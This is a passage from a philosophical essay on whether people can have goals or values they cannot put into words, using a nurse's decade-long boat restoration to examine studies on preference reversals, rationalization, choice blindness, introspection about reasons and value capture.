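Experiments on gambling give Chater better support. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to consider pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two are worth almost exactly the same:

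- Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Anyone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet she chose. The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare. Students also felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so carelessness or indifference can't explain the result.

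Lichtenstein and Slovic think people setting a price start with the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the odds and to what they could lose. When another group named the most they would pay for each bet instead of the least they would accept, the reversal rate fell to about 51%. So the preferences people expressed depended partly on how the experimenters asked.

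In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once. In interviews afterwards, six of them changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them. That person could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, buy that back for less, and start again. Two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his answers, he said "Yeah". Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference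 in Gambling* reports similar reversals in Las Vegas.

These students evidently improvised their opinions of how much some unfamiliar gambles were worth, rather than reading both answers off a ranking already in their heads. But they wanted to win throughout. The nurse may improvise in the same way when she decides what a bronze fitting is worth to her. It is much less plausible that she has improvised every evening for ten years and kept making the same boat better by chance.

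Chater explains this kind of consistency by precedent, comparing people to judges who decide each new case by looking back at earlier ones and reinterpreting them. In an interview with Nautilus, *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths*, he says that past experiences create habits of thought that can be hard to break. But if the nurse's past decisions have left something in her that lasts for years, shapes new decisions and resists change, it is not clear how this differs from a value. A review of his book in Times Higher Education, *The Mind Is Flat*, also raises memory as an objection.

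Blackmore and Troscianko (2018), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, admire Chater's attack on hidden motives, but they think he brings mental depths back when he describes thoughts as water cutting channels in a landscape. They also complain that he never explains what he means by "interpretation", although his theory depends on it. Chater's evidence makes it doubtful that the nurse has a finished statement of her purpose inside her. But Schwitzgebel doesn't think she needs one to value workmanship, so he could accept most of what Chater says about the brain and still say that she values it.

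### Values that change when people describe them

Taylor begins by distinguishing two ways of judging one's desires. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) illustrates them with someone eating ice cream at the beach. If she chooses vanilla over strawberry, she is just following her taste, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. If she sees a child drowning, she thinks that saving the child is worth more than finishing her ice cream, and that she would be a worse person if she didn't care. Taylor calls this strong evaluation because she is judging what is worth wanting, not just what she wants most.

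The nurse could change her mind about the colour of the hull without thinking less of herself, but if she stopped caring whether the hidden joints were sound, she might feel she had lowered her standards. Her concern for the joints would then be a strong evaluation, even though joints aren't a moral matter. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that such a broad definition would count a snob convinced of his clothes' superiority as a strong evaluator. Meijer replies that Taylor does include judgements of style, as long as people regard the thing as worth caring about whether or not they want it.

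Taylor thought that people often have only an inarticulate sense of what matters most to them. They can describe it well or badly, but describing it also tends to change it. Suppose the nurse says that she hates waste. This seems nearly right until she remembers how many planks she has thrown away. She then says that hidden parts should be made as well as visible ones. This fits much better, and it makes her notice the bilge, which she had painted over without repairing. After she repairs it, what she values is a little more definite than before she spoke. This would explain why finding the right words can feel like a discovery and also change a person.

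But Taylor also believes strong evaluations "track some reality", so people can be wrong about what is worth caring about. Meijer says Taylor even regretted the word "evaluation", because it suggests that we create our own values. If the nurse's words describe something independent of her, they can't also create it. The best way to reconcile these claims is to separate the worth of workmanship from her commitment to it. Her words may help settle whether she cares about hidden joints for their own sake or for her grandfather's, but they don't make the joints worth caring about.

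Scripter (2013) complains in *Moral Articulacy* that Taylor never properly explained what he meant by "articulation". This matters for the nurse's case because she might teach her niece to fit a plank by showing her how, running the girl's thumb along the seam and shaking her head until it was right. That lesson may count as articulating her value without words. If it doesn't, Taylor needs to show that a sentence would make her value more definite than the lesson did.

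Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further and suggests that people can acquire a goal by mistaking their past behavior for the pursuit of it. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, proposes that a person looks back and in effect asks what she would have been after if she had been acting consistently for some purpose. She then adopts the answer as a goal and acts on it, and this gives her more behavior to interpret. Someone who helps a neighbour a few times, for example, may conclude that she cares about him and begin to care more. (The psychologist Fiery Cushman has a related theory about rationalization.)

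On Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis, the nurse might have bought the hull on a whim because it was cheap. After two winters, she saw that she had been behaving like a person who finishes what she starts, and from then on she wanted to be one. She would have had the goal for the next eight winters, but not for the first two. Taylor, by contrast, thinks people's descriptions should be faithful to something they already sense.

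Benson-Tilsen admits that his idea has weaknesses. The same behavior fits many purposes, and he doesn't say how a person picks one. He suggests that children who pay special attention to spiders might later conclude that spiders are dangerous, but then asks why they don't conclude that spiders are good to eat. People also sometimes do the opposite of what he would expect, such as treating a good deed as permission to behave badly. He suggests testing the idea by checking whether people keep pursuing a goal when nobody is watching. If they adopted it only to impress others, they should mostly drop it. The nurse works alone, so she is probably not pretending, but that doesn't show where her goal came from.

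### Telling a goal from a habit

All of these theories need a way to distinguish goals from behavior that only looks purposeful. If you stroke a newborn's back on one side of the spine, the baby curves towards that side by reflex, without trying to. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a soap bubble wants a small surface area, since it becomes round again after being disturbed. Saying so makes some sense, but pressure and surface tension explain everything the bubble does.

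William James proposed a test in 1890, based on the idea that a person with a goal tries another way to reach it when something blocks her. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and never go around it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it.

She should also stop when she reaches her goal or can no longer reach it. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen watched greylag geese use their bills to roll stray eggs back to the nest. If the researchers took the egg away halfway through, the goose often kept pulling its bill towards the nest with nothing under it.

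A third test is whether new information changes the behavior. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less once the food had started making them sick, even though no food came during the test. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing, which suggests that their pressing had become a habit. Researchers have had trouble producing this shift to habit in people, so ten years of practice may not have turned the nurse's work into a habit.

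People also tend to feel regret when they fail to reach a goal. Regret is weaker evidence than the others, because people can miss a habit too, but what they regret can help show whether they had a goal.

The restoration easily passes these tests. The nurse cuts a new plank when one splits, stops sanding when the wood is smooth, and would change her plans if a surveyor found rot in the keel. Driving to the shed may be partly a habit, especially if she sometimes finds herself on that road when she meant to go to the shops. It is harder to find out why she is restoring the boat, because several aims would lead her to do the same things on an ordinary evening. She would act differently depending on her aim only if something changed.

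| What happens | If the boat is for sailing | If she values workmanship | If she wants to be out of the house | If going is only a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shed closes for a month | She looks for another shed | She repairs a chair at home with the same care | She takes extra shifts | She feels restless, then gets used to it |
| Her husband goes away for a week | She carries on | She carries on | She stays at home more | She carries on |
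| A surveyor says the hull will never float | She looks for another boat | She may finish the cabin anyway | She carries on | She carries on |
| She launches the boat | She goes sailing | She looks for something else to make well | She finds another reason to go out | She drifts back to the shed |
| What she regrets most | A missed summer | A bad joint, even a hidden one | An evening stuck at home | A break in her routine |

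Launching the boat would complete the restoration, but if the nurse values good workmanship, she will still value it afterward and will set herself a new goal. Someone without that value might simply enjoy having her evenings back.

These predictions are rough, and the nurse may have several aims. She might also take extra shifts because she needs the money. But a guess about her aim becomes more credible if it correctly predicts what she does in several unusual situations, especially when the other guesses would have been wrong. Her colleague could work out some of this without asking her, as he did when he noticed the swimming pool and the power sander.

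Supporters of stored desires would treat the results as evidence of what is in her brain, while for Schwitzgebel the pattern itself would largely be the value. If Chater is right, the results should vary a lot with the setting and what she had recently done. If Taylor or Benson-Tilsen is right, the results might change after she has thought about what she is doing.

### When a person would disown the aim

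Suppose the tests suggest that the nurse goes to the shed mainly to stay out of the house, and that she would be ashamed to learn this. Some philosophers would say that her desire to avoid the house isn't truly her own. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The second want is a second-order desire, a desire about his desires, and it is the one he identifies with. Frankfurt says that when the addict takes the drug anyway, a force other than his own moves him.

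Gary Watson, another American philosopher, thought Frankfurt was right to separate a person from some of her desires but wrong about how to do it. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the whole person. Watson appealed instead to a person's values, meaning what she judges worth pursuing. He imagined a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no good in doing it, so the urge is hers only in the sense that it occurs in her.

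This objection would exclude many unstated aims. The nurse can't endorse a motive she doesn't know about, and she may not have judged it worth pursuing. But a wordless aim can pass the test, since she can judge that a finished seam was worth the trouble without being able to say why.

The best reply is that a person can have a goal without approving of it. If the nurse takes extra shifts when the shed is closed and stays at home when her husband is away, she is adjusting her behaviour to avoid him, even if she is ashamed of it. The urge to drown the child is different because the mother doesn't pursue it at all. If she began checking when the neighbours were out, we would call it more than an urge.

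Endorsement also isn't a reliable guide to which desires are most a person's own. Watson later accepted that people can throw themselves into something they don't judge best, because they find it fun or thrilling. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think that her craving is no part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case to argue that this isn't because the craving is a first-order desire. He might be right. A mother might want to comfort her crying son but wish she didn't, because she grew up believing that comforting boys spoils them. Most of us would probably think that the tenderness is her own and that she should get rid of the disapproval. Nomy Arpaly makes a similar point about Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing that it is wrong to do so.

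Frankfurt and Watson were mainly concerned with freedom, and endorsement may still matter there. It also bears on what the nurse should do next, because learning that she was avoiding her husband wouldn't tell her whether to go on.

### Facts about the nurse and uses of the word "goal"

Jahn and Beck think that the debate over whether attitudes are stored states or dispositions is mainly about what we want our concepts to do. Philosophers who want to explain how the mind works tend to prefer stored states. Schwitzgebel wants a concept that shows how people will act when it matters and encourages them to examine how they live. If the teacher has to look at how she treats the girls before she can claim to believe in equality, she can't excuse her behavior by sincerely saying that she believes in it.

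Carruthers would object to leaving so much to choice. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that anyone who wants to understand mental states has to engage with the science. He thinks a desire includes both an urge to act and a feeling of how good or bad something would be, and that mainly the feeling enters directly into decisions. If he is right, a philosopher who defines desire as an urge to act will misunderstand how people decide, even if the definition is useful for other purposes.

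Some questions about the nurse are factual. A single lasting state may make her wince at filler, redo hidden joints and lose patience with bad bandages, or she may have learned each reaction separately. If there is one state, weakening her concern for joints should also weaken her concern for bandages. Two other factual questions are how much her choices depend on the setting, as Chater's theory implies they do, and whether describing her aim changes what she does afterwards.

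But people could agree about all of this, including what she would do in every row of the table, and still disagree about whether to call a disposition a "value" when no single state lies behind it, or whether to call an aim she would disown "her own goal". No further experiment would settle the disagreement. Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) describes valuing something as a "habitual posture toward the world", but he has also said that we have some choice about how to talk about attitudes.

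If adjusting her actions to reach an end is enough for having a goal, the nurse can have one without being able to say what it is. An advantage of this definition is that both she and her colleague can be wrong about her goal. But it doesn't guarantee that every question about her aim has an answer. Her behavior might fit both a love of workmanship and gratitude to her grandfather equally well, in every situation anyone could think of. Unless a stored state settled the matter, there might then be no fact about whether the boat was for the workmanship or for her grandfather until she told her colleague it was for him and began to live as if it were.

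## What does stating a purpose do to the person who states it?

If the nurse can help settle what the boat is for by telling her colleague, it matters what she tells him. She might find words for an aim she already has, or make one up under pressure and then start living by it.

*On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* (Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, 2014) describes this kind of pressure. Dixon-Luinenburg belonged to a community around the forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Many of its members thought people should start from their "terminal goals", the things they want for their own sake, and work out everything else from there. For two years they asked her what hers were. She would stammer something, then hide in a corner and try to come up with some.

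She could have fitted in by naming a goal such as saving the world. But she would have been lying about her thoughts, and she expected a false picture of her own mind to spoil her plans. She found it more useful to describe herself as a loyal person, because that helped her decide what to do even when she was too rushed or tired to work out the consequences. Loyalty had kept her in jobs and friendships that might not have looked like the best use of her time, and she thought leaving them would have weakened a trait she wanted to have.

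Dixon-Luinenburg also quotes a character in a novel who worries that her thoughts will become tidier and therefore false. The character is even more afraid of forgetting them, so keeping quiet is also risky. Psychologists have studied the first worry by asking people to explain their preferences and checking whether they change.

### Reasons for liking a poster

Timothy Wilson and Nisbett had argued that people often guess at their reasons, and Wilson later studied how this guessing affects them. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Some of the students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Those who didn't do this agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of about 0.55, compared with only about 0.11 for those who did.

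In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to features that were poor guides, while evaluating everything made the courses seem more alike.

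Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't much of a mistake, since you can still enjoy the one you like. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work and, as a better test, looked at whether people stayed happy with what they chose.

Forty-three female students sat, one at a time, in front of five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, one was a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two were photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would read their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, as a surprise gift, picked one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. About 25 days later,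 a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. The experimenter also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it.

| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons about the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the two paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
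| Took home one of the paintings | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction weeks later (standardised; the average is 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

When they rated the posters, the students who gave reasons liked the one they were about to choose as much as the other students liked theirs. They became less satisfied only after they had taken it home.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a Monet at once without knowing why. When she has to explain her reaction, the easiest things to say may be that the colours are a bit drab and haystacks are boring. She takes these to be her reasons and adopts the opinion they support.

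An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a choice. Suppose a student scores the Monet 9 for atmosphere and 4 for subject, and the cat 3 and 8. She normally gives atmosphere a weight of 0.8 and subject 0.2, so the Monet is worth 8.0 to her and the cat 4.0. But atmosphere is hard to describe, so while she is writing, its weight falls to 0.3 and the weight of subject rises to 0.7. The Monet is now worth 5.5 and the cat 6.5, so she takes the cat. Over the next few weeks she stops thinking about her reasons, her usual weights return, and the cat is again worth 4.0 to her.

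The students' written reasons fit this account. On average they gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although students who gave no reasons mostly didn't care for those posters. Among students who gave reasons, the opinions those reasons implied also closely matched their later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

Among students who chose a painting, those who gave reasons were less satisfied on average (−0.10) than those who didn't (0.23). This fits less well with the explanation that students were dissatisfied because they chose a cat poster. The difference could easily be chance, since these groups had only 14 and 19 students, or some students may have switched from one painting to the other. The whole study was also small. In addition, the students who gave reasons spent several minutes studying the posters while the others thought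 about their careers, so the longer look might have changed their minds.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports later experiments on moral dilemmas that make that last explanation less likely. In the first two, people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral norms than people who didn't. In the second, they also took no longer to answer, so extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Other effects were less consistent. Thinking about reasons made people more willing to act in one experiment and less willing in the other.

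There is also good evidence that trying to describe something can interfere with knowledge that is hard to put into words. Jonathan Schooler, who worked on the jam and poster studies, had found with Tonya Engstler-Schooler that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In 2014 more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment, using a video of a bank robbery. People who described the robber shortly before seeing a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to pick him out. These experiments tested memory for faces, not knowledge of purposes, but if the nurse recognises a good evening's work in the way people recognise faces, trying to describe it might make her worse at judging it.

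### Coming to believe a false explanation

The students gave reasons about posters they were free to like or dislike, but people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing options they had actually rejected, and some later came to prefer those options. The group at Lund reported in 2014 that people choosing between the same two faces a second time were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected if an experimenter had earlier handed it to them as their choice. They also rated that face as more attractive when they saw it alone.

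Thomas Strandberg and other members of the group then tested whether explaining the false choice adds to the effect. In a study published in 2018, they asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half the alterations. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

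These results are more worrying for the nurse than those of the poster study. Nobody has deceived her with a secret swap, but if she says "for the exercise" and then defends that answer, defending it could convince her more than giving it did. However, a ten-year habit is harder to shift than political opinions on a questionnaire, and she would have more evidence against her answer every time she switched on the power sander.

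### A useful fiction

Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalizing usually does people good. When people act rationally, they start with beliefs and desires and work out what to do. When they rationalize, they act first, then think up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopt them.

Cushman's argument depends on the fact that people act not only from reasoning but also from instinct, habit and social norms, and that evolution, experience and culture have shaped these to work fairly well. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct, then tells herself she did it because snakes are dangerous. That was not her reason, because she had no such belief when she recoiled. But many snakes are dangerous, and now she knows it. This is why Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction".

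When a person infers a purpose from her own behavior, the new belief is useful because she can reason with it. In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman may obey the taboo without knowing this. If she concludes from her own behavior that the seafood must be dangerous, she can also work out that she shouldn't feed it to someone who is ill, which the taboo doesn't cover.

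Habits fit Cushman's account less easily. Someone who formed a habit because it worked should already have learned from that experience anything she could infer from the habit. He replies that people forget the facts behind a habit, or never notice them, but still keep the habit. People can also learn from a habit which intermediate steps are worth aiming for. A tennis player who always runs to the net after serving may realise that this catches her opponent off balance, and then look for other ways to do so.

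The nurse could learn from her grandfather's habits in the same way. Suppose she seals the cut end of every plank before fitting it because he always did. When her niece asks why, she says that it keeps water out of the end grain. She had never thought of this before, so it wasn't her motive, but wood does soak up water fastest through its ends. She can now see that she should seal the bolt holes too, which he never taught her to do.

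She might find a purpose in this way, as she might a belief. Suppose she notices that she saves the most difficult joints for the evenings after a bad shift, and says that she comes to the shed to do one thing properly. She had no such plan before, but if she adopts the purpose now, she can use it to decide things her habit doesn't cover, such as whether to pay a joiner to fit the cabin.

This works only if she chooses her explanation sensibly. Cushman suggests that people roughly follow Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible an explanation was to begin with and how well it fits what happened. Imagine that the nurse is choosing between two explanations. Because people often take up strenuous hobbies for exercise, she starts by giving "for the exercise" a probability of 0.6 and "to build a good boat" 0.4. She then considers that she uses a power sander and drives past a swimming pool. She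 thinks there is a 0.1 chance she would do this if she wanted exercise, and a 0.8 chance if she wanted a good boat. The probability that she does it for the exercise is now:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

If she answers her colleague without considering the sander or the pool, she is left with 0.6 and gives the wrong reason. If she then adopts that reason as her purpose, she might start sanding by hand, and eventually she might decide that a rowing machine would be more efficient. She would have given up the boat for a purpose that had nothing to do with why she kept going back to it.

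### Objections to the useful fiction

People can count the same evidence twice even when they explain their own behavior sensibly. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, imagine a dog owner who takes the road instead of the river path, partly from habit or instinct. She decides that she must be afraid of the river. The next day, both the old impulse and her new fear keep her away from it. Since the fear alone doesn't explain how strongly she avoids the river, she concludes that she must be more afraid than she thought, and she repeats this reasoning on later walks until she is terrified.

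Cushman doesn't answer this directly in his reply to his critics. The spiral isn't inevitable, because a dog owner who already thinks she is afraid of the river has an explanation for taking the road and may not look for another. But even one round gives the old impulse more influence. Similarly, if the nurse already goes to the shed four nights a week out of habit, and decides because of this that the boat is her life's work, she may start going on a fifth night.

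Stanford and colleagues also point out that people sometimes make their beliefs less accurate by fitting them to their values. In their experiments, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. They suggest that rationalization is useful mainly because it makes people consistent, so others can predict their behavior and will want to cooperate with them. Cushman accepts this as a further benefit. A false reason can provide this benefit as well as a true one can, if the person sticks to it.

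Another objection is that instincts, habits and norms are more trustworthy in some situations than in others. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argue in a commentary on Cushman's article that people learn well from experience in tasks they repeat often and get clear feedback on, such as driving to work. But people choose an education, a spouse or a retirement plan only a few times, and they find out late, if at all, whether they chose well. Someone who sees older colleagues saving little may copy them and then invent a good reason for it, without realising that the colleagues have a more generous pension. The Weinbergs add that people can stay overconfident even with plenty of feedback, citing their father's investment returns over 40 years.

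Cushman concedes that the world may now change too fast for rationalization to work as well as it once did. He hopes that people adjust how much they trust their habits to suit their circumstances, but he doesn't show that they do. This objection matters a great deal in the nurse's case. If she fits a plank badly, the gap soon shows, so she has probably learned something from her planking habits. She gets no comparable feedback on whether she should have spent ten years of evenings on a boat. So when she invents a purpose for the whole project, she may lack the repeated corrections that inform the reasons she invents for sealing a plank.

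Several commentators thought Cushman had overlooked the most familiar kind of rationalization, in which people excuse themselves. For example, people who rationalize gender bias in hiring tend to show more of it. Cushman agrees that there are two kinds, one that flatters people and one that helps them reason, and says the same mental mechanism might produce both. If so, the nurse can't tell from the inside which kind she is engaged in. "I come here to do one thing properly" might summarise what she has learned in ten years, or she might say it because it sounds better than "I come here to avoid my husband".

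Others doubted that the effect was large enough to matter. In one experiment that Cushman had cited, Tali Sharot and her colleagues tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Their liking for the place they thought they had chosen rose by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. Cushman replied that the experimenters had picked the destination at random, so a sensible person would learn very little from the "choice". A travel agency customer who feels strongly drawn to Greece, but can't say why, has more to learn by asking herself why.

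This explains the small effect well, but it also means that the usual experiments can't show that rationalization is helpful. Cushman cites some evidence from problem-solving. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the ball's price, some people immediately give the right answer, five cents, and only afterward work out a correct explanation for it. But this example comes from arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. Cushman leaves it to future experiments to establish how often people benefit from rationalizing.

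One of the commentaries, by Walter Veit, Daniel Dennett and others, gives an account of stated beliefs that also fits stated purposes. They distinguish the simple beliefs we can attribute to anyone who behaves sensibly from "opinions", which people form by committing themselves to a sentence. An opinion may be wrong about what caused someone's past behavior but still describe a real pattern in it and guide what the person does next. Dixon-Luinenburg's "I'm a loyal person" could work like this. She had stayed loyal to friends before she said so, and saying it gave her something to live up to.

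### Taking a purpose off the shelf

People also pick up purposes that others have already put into words or numbers. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who planned a long holiday in Europe with two old friends and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and they refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They cancelled dinners when they had not walked enough that day. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and they had no comparable score for a good dinner.

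Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone has rich or still-developing values, encounters a simplified version of them in her surroundings, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. She may do this willingly, and may even go on describing her values as before. For example, an academic may still say he cares about truth but judge each article by its citation count.

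A person can use a simple measure without being captured by it. Somebody who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might count her steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. Nguyen thinks this is sensible, because she still judges the count by her own richer idea of health. But he has noticed that people who start this way sometimes forget why they were counting.

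His book *The Score*, published in January 2026, develops the idea and begins with his own career. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he was so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years. He recovered by ignoring the profession's measures of success and following his curiosity. He doesn't claim to have a method for others. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes his answer to whether people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

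Someone with an unstated aim may be especially easy to capture. Nguyen allows that a person who has not yet worked out her values may adopt a ready-made one instead. If the nurse has told her colleague that the boat is for exercise, the colleague might give her a fitness watch. She might then score higher on it for sanding by hand than for spending an hour looking at a plank and deciding not to use it. A boat show that awarded points for original fittings could affect her similarly. In either case, she would find it much easier to say why she was working on the boat.

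Nguyen's main complaint is that such values don't fit the person who adopts them. Institutions design their measures to count and compare large numbers of people, not to help any one of them enjoy life. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people improve their goals by living with them for a while and noticing whether they are interested or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to progress up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then decided to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could, and began to enjoy himself.

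His new goal was easy enough to put into words, so words were not the problem. He had arrived at this goal by noticing how his climbing days went, but he had accepted the difficulty scale as given.

### What explicit goals are good for

For some purposes, a clear goal is much better than a vague one. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades comparing the effects of specific, difficult goals with those of instructions to do one's best. Latham also worked on the disputed cues described earlier, but in this research people know what their goal is. In a study from the 1970s, logging crews were loading their trucks to only about 60% of the legal weight. Latham and a colleague gave them a goal of 94%, and within a few months the loads had risen to about 90%. In a 2002 review of the research, Locke and Latham reported that specific, difficult goals raised performance by 0.42 to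 0.80 standard deviations, depending on which summary of the studies one used.

They think such goals work by directing people's attention, making them try harder and persist longer, and prompting them to look for better methods. People also need to be committed to the goal and to know how they are doing. "Finish the hull by spring" meets these conditions. The nurse can count the planks she has left and work out how many she must fit each week. She can't do this with "do one thing properly", even if it describes her well.

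A specific goal can also make people neglect whatever it leaves out. In 1990 Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to improve a paragraph that had errors in both grammar and content. Students told to correct the grammar fixed fewer content errors than those told only to do their best. Locke and Latham found that a demanding target could also make people do worse when they were still learning a complicated task, and that they were better off aiming to learn.

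Goal-setting research shows that people get more done when they know exactly what they are trying to do, but it doesn't show that everyone who lacks a final purpose should choose one. The logging crews already knew why they were loading trucks, but the nurse can set a date for the hull and still not know why she wants it.

Other people benefit when the nurse states a goal. In his reply, Cushman notes that "eat these cookies" is poor advice for someone with a peanut allergy, while "I eat these because I love the peanuts" lets the listener decide whether to eat them. People who only see the nurse go to the shed can't plan around her goal. If she says that she wants to sail with her niece next summer, the niece can learn to sail, the nurse's husband can plan the holidays, and the boatyard can book a crane.

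They can also tell her that she is making a mistake. Once she has said she wants a boat to sail next summer, her colleague can point out that a sound second-hand one would cost less than the oak she has just ordered. She might then buy one, or realise that sailing was not the point. If she had never given a reason, he would have had nothing to object to. But his objection helps only if she treats it as a test of what she said. If she feels she has to win the argument, she may talk herself further into the wrong purpose, as some of the people with the altered political opinions seem to have done.

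### When to put it into words

Whether explaining a preference does harm depends largely on whether the easiest reasons to give are the ones that matter. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones. People can say many more things about a painting, most of which may have nothing to do with why they like it. The nurse's choice of a plank is more like the can opener, and the whole boat is more like the painting.

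Knowing the subject seems to help too. In the poster study, giving reasons lowered satisfaction most among students who had taken few art courses. Their average satisfaction was −0.54 if they gave reasons and 0.21 if they didn't. Among students who had taken more courses, the figures were −0.02 and 0.14. This difference between the groups was too uncertain to rely on by itself, but an earlier study of political attitudes had found a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues think that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs about a subject, so whichever reason comes to mind is likely to support what they already felt. The nurse knows a lot about boats after ten years, but she may not know as much about herself.

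Whether thinking helps also depends on what the person is trying to decide. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* notes that a poster's only use is to please its owner, so her immediate reaction is a good guide, and thinking it over can only lead her away from that reaction. When the immediate reaction is a bad guide, people should gain from thinking. Wilson and colleagues likewise say it would be good if examining the reasons for racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking changed those feelings. The nurse might be glad to weaken her wish to go to the shed if it came from dread of a conversation at home.

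Studies that Wilson and colleagues cite found that people could concentrate on how they felt about something without disrupting their attitudes, as long as they didn't try to explain the feeling. The nurse's colleague might learn more by asking what a good evening in the shed is like than by asking what the boat is for. The nurse could say that she likes the smell of the oak and loses track of the time, without committing herself to an explanation of why she is building it.

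She could also give her reasons more time. The students in the poster study wrote for a few minutes and chose a poster soon afterwards. Benjamin Franklin recommended a slower method to Joseph Priestley, in a letter quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Over three or four days, he listed the motives for and against in two columns as they occurred to him, then waited another day or two before deciding. A longer list might include things that are hard to think of at first. But repeating the exercise may not be enough. In a study mentioned by Wilson and colleagues, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

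It would probably help more to test a stated purpose against experience. If the nurse thinks she may be working on the hull to have one thing in her life that she does properly, she can treat this as a guess, work by it for a month, and see whether the evenings get better or duller. Meanwhile she can tell her family that she means to finish the hull by spring and hasn't decided what comes after. Her family could then plan around her, and she wouldn't have to defend a purpose she had made up on the spot.

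## Can someone have good reasons they cannot give?

Suppose the nurse tells her colleague that the boat matters to her but she can't say why. He may answer that she then has no good reason to spend another winter on it. He is now asking what counts in favour of the work rather than what moves her, and he assumes that she could tell him if anything did. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and psychologists have studied people who make firm moral judgements and then run out of reasons for them.

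### The student who read the plays

Ebels-Duggan thinks the colleague is wrong. She compares the student who came to love Shakespeare by reading him with one who has memorised a list of great writers that includes Shakespeare's name. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Both students correctly believe that Shakespeare is a great writer. The one who has read the plays has the better grounds, because he has experienced for himself what is good about them.
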